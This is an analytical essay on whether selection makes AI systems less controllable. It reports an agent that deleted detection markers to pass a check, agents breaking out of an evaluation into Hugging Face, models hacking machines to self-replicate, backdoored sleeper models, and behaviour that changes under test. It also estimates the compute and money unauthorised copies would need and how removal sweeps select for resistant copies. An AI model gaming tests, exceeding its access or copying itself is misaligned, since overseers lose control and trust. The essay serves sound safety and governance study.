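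Boudry and Friederich use air travel to argue that competition need not force developers to select for the wrong things. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because security failures could ruin an airline, as they helped to ruin Pan Am after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. The comparison is encouraging, but it depends on failures being hard to hide. Everyone hears about a plane crash, whereas the users of a model that flatters them may never learn that it gave bad advice. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft or reactors, and that its workings are more opaque.

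They would expect the same selfish traits that Hendrycks does, if AI systems competed and reproduced without human supervision for many generations.

### Many breeders, and several stages of selection

Müller and colleagues published their case in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026 and included objections to the domestication argument. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers these objections. In July the journal printed a condensed version of his answer as a letter, with a reply.

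One objection is that domestication presumes central control, whereas users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify an open-weight model. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that most breeding in history was decentralised too. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a common plan, and often without realising they were breeding anything. He adds that having many breeders with different tastes should make AI systems less likely to all converge on one type, selfish or otherwise.

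This argument is persuasive for traits on which tastes differ, but not for traits that nearly everyone rewards. If each of 10,000 users wants a different personality but almost all of them prefer a model that agrees with them, the models' personalities will diverge while agreeableness spreads through the whole population of models.

Another objection is that selection acts at several stages of a model's life. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack. A variant's fitness is roughly the product of its success at each stage, so a later stage can reverse the effect of an earlier one. Suppose a company approves 90% of its frank variants and 60% of its flattering ones, but users make twice as many copies of each approved flattering variant as of each approved frank one. The relative fitness of the frank variants is 0.9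 × 1 = 0.9 and that of the flattering ones is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so flattery spreads even though the company selects against it.

Boudry accepts that this can do harm but denies that it is blind selection. He compares such AI systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies deliberately made addictive to raise their profits. His view seems right for a criminal who wants a hacking tool, but less clearly so for the flattery example. There, the company wanted frank models, the users wanted a pleasant conversation, and no one chose the population that resulted. Darwin described something in between, which he called "unconscious selection". People keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to, unlike a breeder who aims at a particular result.

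Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced an effect of this kind experimentally in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives along with a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the simulation replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

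In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent lost money unless it answered at least 80% of the problems correctly. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. A language model usually needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers, but the prompts that spread, including one that began "You are a silent calculator", contained instructions not to.

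No agent in the experiment knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, which rules out planning. The researchers also ran a version without payments, in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could have been chance, but it suggests that the rewriting itself favoured careful prompts. In terms of the Price equation, imperfect inheritance probably raised accuracy in the token market, but selection lowered it by more.

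The experiment supports Müller and colleagues on one point, because it shows that setting a price is different from choosing a result. The rule charged for tokens, and accuracy fell too because it is correlated with token use. A customer who checked the answers would have stopped paying for them, but the market had no such customer. The finding therefore applies best to work that buyers cannot or do not check. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense, since the agents kept their costs low while giving useless answers. The experiment did not test whether agents would resist control.

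### Does selection for intelligence make AI harder to control?

A farmer can select cows for milk yield without making them better at escaping. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that has let people control other species. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selecting AI for intelligence could make it better at deceiving people and escaping.

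Quantitative genetics has a standard way to describe traits that change together. Applied to AI, it gives the change in average controllability per generation as roughly

Δc = G_ac β_a + G_cc β_c

Here β_a and β_c are the strengths of selection for ability and for controllability. G_cc is the heritable variation in controllability, and G_ac measures how much ability and controllability vary together. For milk yield, G_ac is close to zero. Müller and colleagues in effect claim that G_ac is negative for AI. If it were −0.3, with G_cc equal to 1, selection for controllability would have to be at least 0.3 times as strong as selection for ability to keep controllability from declining.

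Boudry thinks that ability and controllability are largely independent. He gives the example of chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. The best ones now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to switch off. In his view, a desire to survive or dominate does not come with intelligence, but would have to be programmed in or evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection.

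The example shows that great ability in one field need not bring any drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so improving it gives it no new way to cause trouble. Customers now pay for agents that write software, find security flaws and work for hours without supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. That explanation doesn't require a drive to survive, and there is no sign that generations of selection for escape produced the behaviour. The attack did require skills that developers deliberately improve. For such agents, G_ac is probably negative, though no one has a good estimate of its size.

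Developers also select for controllability, and in the equation, strong enough selection for it (a large β_c) can outweigh a negative G_ac. Selection may be that strong in practice. Boudry cites the analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release new models has given companies a reason to build better alignment tools and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. But developers can select for controllability only if they can tell which systems are controllable.

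### Can breeders select against what they cannot see?

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its "phenotype", meaning its outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in every ten million tasks, a developer who runs a million tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If the released model then does 100 million tasks a day, it will fail badly about ten times a day.

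Boudry agrees that this is a risk but points out that it was true of nearly all domestication. Breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had also noted that crop breeding sometimes goes wrong, as when new potato varieties were poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. Domestication is a less comforting precedent for AI because a company can put a new model into millions of conversations on the day of its release, while a bad potato variety spreads only as fast as farmers can plant it. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a dog cannot do.

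If some models show a dangerous trait only outside tests, selecting models by their test behaviour makes the population safer but the remaining danger harder to find. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a dangerous trait, which appears during tests in 80 of them and only outside tests in the other 20. Developers reject 95% of the 80 and keep all the other models. The trait's share falls from 10% to 2.6%, because only 24 of the remaining 924 models have it. But tests cannot reveal the trait in 20 of those 24, so the hidden form has risen from one-fifth of cases to five-sixths.

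Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that a selfish AI could hide its motives to pass selection, and reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They argue that for the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that natural selection creates selfish AI, but it is less effective against the claim that selection preserves hidden traits, which may have come from training or a designer's mistake.

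Müller and colleagues said in their original paper that models already show "deceptive competence" and hidden triggers that persist through ordinary safety training. Boudry complained that they gave no reference. The description fits a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment shows that a hidden trait can survive attempts to select against it, but not that such traits arise on their own.

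When models seem to lie or blackmail without such training, Boudry attributes most of this to their ability to continue a story. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. Companies also retrain models that behave this way, so the behaviour lowers fitness. Müller and colleagues answered that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that the AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself.

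In his rejoinder, Boudry argues that real deception requires something that stands to gain from it. A moth with false eyes on its wings knows nothing about them, but its genes become more common when the trick works. He argues that a language model has no such feedback, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. He relies on Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on things like parameters, not on whole systems.

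Selection on parameters can still supply the feedback that Boudry is looking for, however. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers and then adjusting the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. If raters cannot tell a convincing false answer from a true one, this strengthens whatever parameters produced the convincing answer. The "locus" is then a pattern in the weights instead of a whole agent, much as the gene and not the moth is the locus in Boudry's own example. No drive to survive follows from this, and Drexler's point remains a good reason not to expect one. But selection below the level of the whole system can still favour misleading behaviour. (Harris reaches a related result for AI systems that design their successors.)

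### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The disputed test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It evolves coding agents, programs that direct a language model to read, write and test software. The name refers to an older theoretical proposal for a machine that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that a change would be an improvement. The newer system makes a change and then tests whether it helped.

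The system starts with one agent in an archive. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its failed attempts and rewrites part of its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because a poor design sometimes leads to a good one several steps later.

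The agents' code varies, including their tools, instructions and the order in which they do things. A new agent inherits all of its parent's code except the parts the parent changed. The underlying language model stays the same throughout, so its weights do not evolve. The researchers chose the two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bugs in published software, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for trying several solutions and choosing between them.

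Müller and colleagues write that techniques of this kind are "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. The agents write their own variations, the search has no fixed endpoint, and agents that get better at the benchmarks also get better at producing further improvements. By contrast, a maize plant with larger cobs is no better at breeding maize.

Boudry considers it ordinary breeding. People selected the benchmarks, the scores largely determined which agents had offspring, and no agent reproduced outside the experiment. He contrasts it with Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Tierra's creator gave the programs no task, and some evolved into parasites that used other programs' instructions to copy themselves.

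Boudry's reading fits the experiment better. The breeder and ecosystem scenarios differ in who controls copying, while letting agents write their own variations only changes where variation comes from. The agents also had no way to obtain hardware. The researchers paid for the computing, and evolution stopped when they stopped running the experiment. For the system to become an ecosystem, the agents would have to be able to change the tests, or their number of offspring would have to depend on computing they obtained themselves.

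One of the experiments came close to the second possibility. The researchers asked the system to reduce a fault in which the language model claimed to have used a tool when it had not. A program detected these false claims by looking for markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, without fixing the fault. The researchers caught this because they had a record of every change in every lineage. People kept control of reproduction throughout, but selection still favoured an agent that defeated the purpose of the test.

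### Words and predictions

Part of this dispute is about terminology. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* says that the field models artificial rather than natural selection, even though its robots vary, inherit traits and compete. But Godfrey-Smith gives the distinction no theoretical importance, and Boudry and Friederich call it a merely verbal question whether breeding should count as natural selection.

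The word "selfish" causes a similar problem. One can say that a flattering model manipulates its users into copying it, or that users copy it because they like flattery. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about cocker spaniels. One could say that the dogs' genes cleverly exploit the human weakness for floppy ears, or just that people like floppy ears, and either way one would predict that floppy ears will spread.

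Hendrycks expects competition to weaken oversight until unwanted traits spread faster than people remove them, while Boudry expects companies to keep selecting for obedience because customers and regulators demand it. Better scores on alignment tests support Boudry's view only to the extent that the tests detect hidden traits. A more informative test would follow particular lineages to see whether problems found after release, relative to usage, become rarer with each version. Rana and Singh likewise want measurable thresholds, since regulators cannot easily tell breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios without them.

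Boudry and Müller's group also disagree about how soon people could lose control of copying. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities but argue that they make the ecosystem scenario possible. In their original paper, they had asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with an immense history of selection in the wild, while AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant that the routes by which new diseases reach people were known before the pandemic and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all those routes in advance, or could map the equivalent routes for AI.

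Müller and colleagues add that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should act before they are certain. Boudry distrusts this precautionary principle because avoiding a technology has downsides too. He blames the principle for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution in countries that burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. But he is open to an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he agrees that governments should ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

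Such a ban would not affect most copying today, because people do it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues go further and recommend that the reproduction of AI systems remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this would end the free copying of open-weight models, which Boudry regards as just another form of breeding.

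## Would AI copies running without permission evolve, and could they be removed?

If AI copies were running without permission, no one would be choosing which ones survive, and selection would favour whatever helped them spread and keep running. No one has yet found a population of such copies. But researchers have built digital worlds in which programs copy themselves without human selection, and have tested whether current AI agents could copy themselves onto new computers.

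### Programs left to evolve

Tierra is the best-known of these worlds. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself, in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program got regular turns on the processor and could read and run its neighbours' instructions but not write over them. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting programs, usually the oldest or those that made the most errors. The simulator also occasionally flipped a bit at random, so some offspring differed from their parents.

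In Tierra, a single flipped bit was enough to produce a parasite. Programs in Tierra mark places in their own code with short patterns. In the original program, 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the program. A mutation could turn the first pattern into the second, so that the program measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45. Its offspring lacked the copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But when a program looked for a routine it lacked, it also searched nearby memory, and if a neighbour had the routine, it ran the neighbour's. The short programs competed well for space because they had less to copy.

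An arms race followed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and then a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could get around their resistance. Other programs became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Ray hadn't planned any of this, and he argued that evolving programs find ways of exploiting one another that "we would never think of", and that selection by a human designer can never be as creative.

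Ray wrote the first program himself, but self-copying can also arise by chance. In the simulations in *Computational Life* (2024), random programs ran one another's code until one happened to copy itself, and its descendants took over the whole grid.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave programs of this kind a task. They filled 32 grids with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, and assigned each grid a polynomial for its programs to calculate. A program that gave correct answers had a 100% chance of interacting with another program in that round, before any deduction for running time, while one that failed had a 30% chance. In an interaction, the computer joined two programs end to end and ran the result. A program reproduced only if its own instructions copied it over its partner, so a program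 that calculated well but could not copy itself soon disappeared.

The programs' abilities to copy themselves and to solve polynomials evolved together, but not steadily. The first programs to copy themselves successfully used all 32 bytes for copying, and fewer polynomials were solved while they spread. Later programs could copy themselves with just a few bytes, which left the rest for solving polynomials.

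The researchers also imposed a "metabolic cost" by lowering a program's chance of interacting if it took many steps to solve its task. At their usual setting, a successful program that ran for the full 512 steps had a 70% chance of interacting, while one that stopped after 64 steps had a 96% chance. This penalty shortened running times, because programs evolved to halt once they had the answer, but it did not change how often solutions appeared.

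In a minority of runs, programs also came to behave differently during the test. One of the processor's storage slots always held zero during an interaction, but during the test it held the input to the polynomial, which was usually not zero. Some programs evolved to halt early only if the slot was not zero. No one had intended the slot as a signal, and the programs were far too simple to understand that they were being tested. Selection can therefore produce different behaviour during tests without any intention to deceive.

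In both worlds, the programs were given their hardware. Tierra's simulator provided processor time to every new program, and the grids always had room for 524,288 programs. The metabolic cost was subtracted from a probability, and the programs didn't have to pay for electricity. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what selection does to copies that are already running, but not about whether copies could get machines to run on.

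Ray notes that giving every program equal turns on the processor favours short programs, and in later runs the shortest self-copying program had only 22 instructions. Unauthorised AI copies that had to pay for their computing would probably face similar pressure to become small.

### Can AI agents copy themselves?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for the necessary skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, installing the model on them and keeping it running. AISI runs them in a closed environment, with imitation cloud providers and payment services where possible.

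According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computers, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

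RepliBench tests each part of replication separately. AISI treats failure on the parts as evidence that a model cannot replicate, but it does not treat success as proof that the model can. Completing the whole process is harder because one mistake can end it. If a model had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested self-replication from start to finish. They told an agent to break into a second computer in their laboratory and leave a working copy of a model there. The target had one easily exploited flaw, no defences and suitable accelerators. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions.

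| Model in charge | Release | Weights copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Another model's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Another model's | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Another model's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Another model's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open weights | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | Its own | 33% |

These rates leave out the attempts in which a model refused. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 attempts. Counting those refusals, it left a working copy in only 7% of all attempts. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their companies' servers, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. The 81% figure therefore measures how well Claude could install another model rather than reproduce.

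Even so, the improvement in less than a year is striking, as is the small Qwen model's performance. In a separate demonstration, the Qwen model copied itself onto three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had rented the machines and prepared a flaw in each, but no one helped the model after the first instruction.

The copies multiplied, but there is no sign that they evolved. They all received the same weights and instructions, so there was only one variant. Heritable variation would not be hard to add. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. If such an agent copied itself along with these improvements, its copies would inherit what it had learned, and those with better prompts, skills or memory might leave more copies.

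The agents also copied themselves because someone told them to. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models did try under particular conditions. In one test, more than half of the models attempted it when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service working. Even if this inclination were rare at first, the copies that replicated most readily would soon make up most of the population, provided the inclination were heritable and copies could find machines.

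OpenAI's evaluation started the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and they are not known to have left new copies of themselves anywhere, so nothing reported about the break-in amounts to heritable copying.

Escaped copies would at first have the traits their developers gave them. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails after generations without owners, and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An obedient model might likewise stay fairly harmless for some time. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, because AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusal of harmful requests. Anyone who released a model to attack other computers would probably do this first.

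### What would an unauthorised copy need?

Air and colleagues report that the larger Qwen model they tested, with 122 billion weights, needed two Nvidia H100 accelerators, which rent for $5–8 an hour together. The smaller one ran on a single older A100, which rents for $1–2 an hour.

Companies don't publish the size of their largest models, but the trillion-weight model described earlier would take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights. An operator would probably use 16 (two standard servers) to leave room for the calculations. A service with many users would need more.

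| Model | Accelerators | Power, with cooling | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 1 A100 | About 1 kW | $9,000–18,000 |
| 122 billion weights | 2 H100s | About 3 kW | $44,000–70,000 |
| 1 trillion weights | 16 H100s | About 25 kW | $350,000–560,000 |

The power figures are rough estimates, and the rent for the largest model assumes the same price per accelerator as for the 122-billion-weight model. Twenty-five kilowatts is about what 20 American homes use on average. A data centre could easily supply one copy, but 1,000 copies would need 25 megawatts, enough that someone would notice the electricity bill.

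Copies that rented their machines would be limited by how much money they had. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that criminals collected about $800 million in 2024 through ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays. If AI copies took all that money and spent it only on rent, they could keep about 1,400 to 2,300 copies of the trillion-weight model running for a year, or 46,000 to 91,000 copies of the smallest one. With $10 million, they could run only 18 to 28 copies of the larger model for a year.

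Copies that stole computing power would avoid paying rent but would have to find suitable machines. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because few servers reachable over the internet have the right accelerators. Finding machines may get easier as capable models get smaller and more companies buy accelerators. The small Qwen models are already about small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards.

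Small populations also evolve less predictably. A rule of thumb in genetics is that chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size. In a population of 25 copies, a variant would need an advantage of about 4% or more for selection to have much effect. The seizure of a single server could eliminate the best variant by chance. Unauthorised copies of the largest models would be few at first, so they would evolve erratically. Small models could number in the thousands, which makes them better candidates for sustained evolution, provided that they are still capable enough to copy themselves.

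### The record of computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The first is usually said to be Creeper, which an engineer wrote as an experiment in 1971. In 1988 the Morris worm got out of control and infected several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Many worms have followed, but none has taken over the internet for long.

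Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. He thinks self-replicating AI will probably escape at some point, by accident or because someone releases it, and would be very hard to eradicate. But he expects an arms race like the one between virus writers and security companies, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He also expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

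The worm Conficker supports both parts of his view. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers, although Microsoft had already released an update that fixed the flaw it used. Companies worked together to cut it off from its makers, and it did far less damage than many had feared. Yet more than ten years later, it was still running on several hundred thousand machines that no one had updated. A program can therefore survive for a long time without threatening everything else. Other worms have done more harm. In 2017, NotPetya spread through company networks and wiped their computers, causing damage that the US government estimated at about $10 billion.

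Computer worms hardly evolve, so in that respect they are a poor guide to evolving AI. Ray observed in 1991 that computer viruses and worms could replicate "but fortunately, not" evolve. Nearly every random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer with a language that tolerated such changes better, partly to make evolution possible and partly so that nothing in it could run on a real machine. Some viruses scramble their own code to avoid detection, but this doesn't change what they can do. When a worm improves, it is usually because a programmer has written a new version.

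An AI agent can read an error message, rewrite a tool and test whether the new one works, so it does not have to rely on random changes. It also need not depend on a single flaw. A worm stops spreading once an update fixes the flaw it uses, but the small Qwen model found a different flaw on each of its three targets.

AI copies are also at a disadvantage compared with worms because they are far larger and need more powerful hardware. In January 2003 the worm Slammer, 376 bytes long, infected most of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. The weights of the larger Qwen model take up about 119 gigabytes, over 300 million times as much, and each copy in Air and colleagues' experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. Slammer could run on an ordinary office server, which cannot run a large model at a useful speed.

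An agent could avoid the size problem by copying only its instructions and tools, which are small files, and sending its questions to a model that a company runs. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration in which malicious text spread between applications that used language models. The text contained no model of its own and relied on the one in each application, much as a virus relies on a cell. Agents and text of this kind could vary and spread quickly, but the company that runs the model could cut them off by blocking an account or filtering the text. This would make them easier to remove than copies with their own weights, unless they could switch to another model.

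### Does removing copies select for resistance?

Antibiotics kill most of the bacteria they reach, and the survivors are often resistant. Müller and colleagues argue that the same would happen with AI. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, unless the control is perfect.

Suppose that 1,000 unauthorised copies are running and 10 of them (1%) have a heritable trait that makes them harder to find. Defenders sweep for copies at regular intervals, and each sweep removes 90% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the resistant ones. The first sweep leaves 99 ordinary copies and 5 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 1% to about 5%. Because resistant copies are five times as likely to survive, the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows fivefold with each sweep.

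The numbers depend on whether the survivors can multiply. In the table, "refilling" means that the survivors multiply back to a total of 1,000, in the same proportions, before the next sweep.

| Sweep | Resistant share afterwards | Copies left, with refilling | Copies left, without refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 20% | 119 | 12 |
| 3 | 56% | 181 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 86% | 323 | 0.7 |

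When the population refills between sweeps, the sweeps become less effective as its makeup changes. The first removes 90% of copies, but the fourth removes only 68%. As Müller and colleagues warn, the defenders have in effect selected for copies that their method is bad at removing.

Without refilling, the resistant share rises just as fast, but on average fewer than one copy remains after four sweeps. If each copy's fate is independent, the chance that none remain is 48% after four sweeps and 96% after eight. Defenders who stopped after four might leave a single resistant copy that could multiply again.

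Access to hardware therefore makes a large difference to whether the copies persist. Ordinary copies would have to multiply tenfold between sweeps to maintain their numbers, but resistant ones would only have to double. If defenders can prevent the surviving copies from doubling before the next sweep, by taking back stolen servers or closing accounts used to rent servers, even the resistant population shrinks. The scarcity of accelerators helps defenders, because a copy that loses 16 of them cannot easily find another 16. Bacteria in a patient, by contrast, can often regrow from a few survivors in days.

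The example also assumes that some copies are already resistant and that resistance has no drawbacks. A copy that hides by working slowly might earn less money or spread less often, so ordinary copies could become more common again between sweeps. But agents that can redesign themselves might develop new forms of resistance faster than mutation would, and might do so after seeing how defenders caught other copies.

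Doctors slow the evolution of drug resistance in HIV by giving patients several drugs at once, because a virus that resists one of them usually doesn't resist them all. Using several removal methods at once might work similarly against AI copies. If one copy in 1,000 could escape each of three methods, and the abilities were independent, only one in a billion could escape all three. But the abilities might not be independent, since an agent that was good at noticing defenders could perhaps avoid every method.

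Removing copies early also helps. The biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read argued in 2017 that resistance to vaccines is rarer than resistance to drugs partly because vaccines usually act before a germ has multiplied in the body, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. By the same logic, removing the first ten copies would carry much less risk of resistance than removing the next ten thousand.

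Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. Vaccination never reached everyone, which shows that imperfect control can still eliminate something that reproduces. But smallpox had no animal host, and its rash made cases easy to find. An AI model can survive as a file on a disk that no one is searching, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Defenders could therefore remove every unauthorised copy that was running and still face new ones later. Those new copies would lack any resistance that had evolved since the file was saved, unless someone had saved a resistant version.

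### Who should control copying?

Müller and colleagues want central control over AI reproduction to be complete because they expect AI systems to evolve resistance to imperfect control. Nearly complete control may be possible for the most advanced closed models, since a few companies hold the weights and already try to keep others from copying them. It is too late for open-weight models, because people have downloaded them many times and no authority could find every file. Central control would also give whoever held it great power over a technology with many legitimate uses.

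The argument that control must be perfect also seems too strong. In the example above, control that misses half of the resistant copies still eliminates them if they cannot double in number between sweeps. Controlling hardware is more practical than controlling files, because a government can ask a cloud provider who is renting 16 accelerators but cannot search every disk. Identity checks by cloud providers and payment services would help, especially since models struggled with such checks in the first RepliBench results, which AISI published in 2025. These checks would not stop copies from running on stolen machines or with providers that didn't cooperate.

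Rana and Singh propose rules for developers instead. Before releasing an important agent, a developer would have to assess whether it could become a lineage, using the five properties described earlier. The developer would also keep lineage records, which would show where each prompt, memory, tool and modified model came from. Release would depend on conditions such as these:

- The agent cannot obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision.
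- Each variant carries a digital signature that the developer can revoke.
- The agent runs in a restricted environment, and someone independent logs its riskiest actions.
- The agent passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance, including in unfamiliar conditions.

The ban on obtaining cloud computers is probably the most useful condition, because it restricts access to the resource that unauthorised copies would find hardest to replace. The lineage records would also provide the evidence of descent needed to distinguish selection from redesign. But the records would cover only developers who kept them, and revoking a signature stops an agent only if the computer it runs on checks signatures.

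Rana and Singh call their conditions "thresholds" but give no numbers. One natural measure is the average number of new unauthorised copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If this is below one, the population dies out. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections, and it can be estimated the same way here, by multiplying the number of times a copy tries to replicate each day, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and the number of days a copy lasts.

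Suppose that a copy makes one attempt a day and lasts ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, a copy makes 0.6 new ones on average, and the population shrinks. At 33%, it makes 3.3, and the population grows quickly. If defenders found copies within two days, that would fall to 0.66. These success rates come from easy targets that already had suitable accelerators, so the real rates are probably much lower today. A regulator could still limit the number of new copies each copy makes and require developers to test against that limit as models improve.

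Anthropic and OpenAI now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once listed it as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's set of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. Meanwhile, the measured success rate at installing a working copy rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart.

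## What does selection do when AI systems design their own successors?

Air and colleagues' copies were identical, so selection could not act on them. AI systems that design their successors would produce new variants in every generation, but these would differ from the variants biologists assumed when they worked out the mathematics of natural selection. Mutations are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can roughly reverse an earlier one. A designed successor, by contrast, may share little with its parent, and the old design may never return.

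### Why directed variation matters

Random changes have to be small to have much chance of helping. In 1930, Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. If the focus is nearly right, a tiny random turn of the knob has about an even chance of improving it, but a large random turn will almost certainly make it worse.

Directed variation, in which a designer makes a change because it is likely to help, removes this limit. An engineer can replace a whole component of a program and have the new version work. Harris shows why direction matters by counting the possible programs that fit in one terabyte. The count has about 2.4 trillion digits, and nearly all of these programs would crash or run forever without doing anything. Random search would not find a working AI system among them.

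In the Price equation, the effect of redesign is part of the second term, the average difference between successors and their parents. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so in biology this term usually works against selection. Good designers could make it large and positive, but directed changes can also make successors steadily worse. Suppose each system designs a successor that scores 1% lower than itself on some measure of honesty. After 60 generations the score would be 45% lower, even if honesty made no difference to which systems people ran.

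An AI system can design a successor by changing its prompts, tools or code, without rewriting its own weights. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts such changes as "recursive self-design" if an AI-driven process proposes them, an external test influences which versions survive, and the surviving versions can serve as the starting point for the next round. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets these conditions, so self-design already exists for agents, but people still do much of the work of designing the models those agents run on.

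### How much AI research do AI systems do?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular estimate of how much of the company's research its model Claude carries out. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large portions under close direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously, which would mean finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without human involvement. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them.

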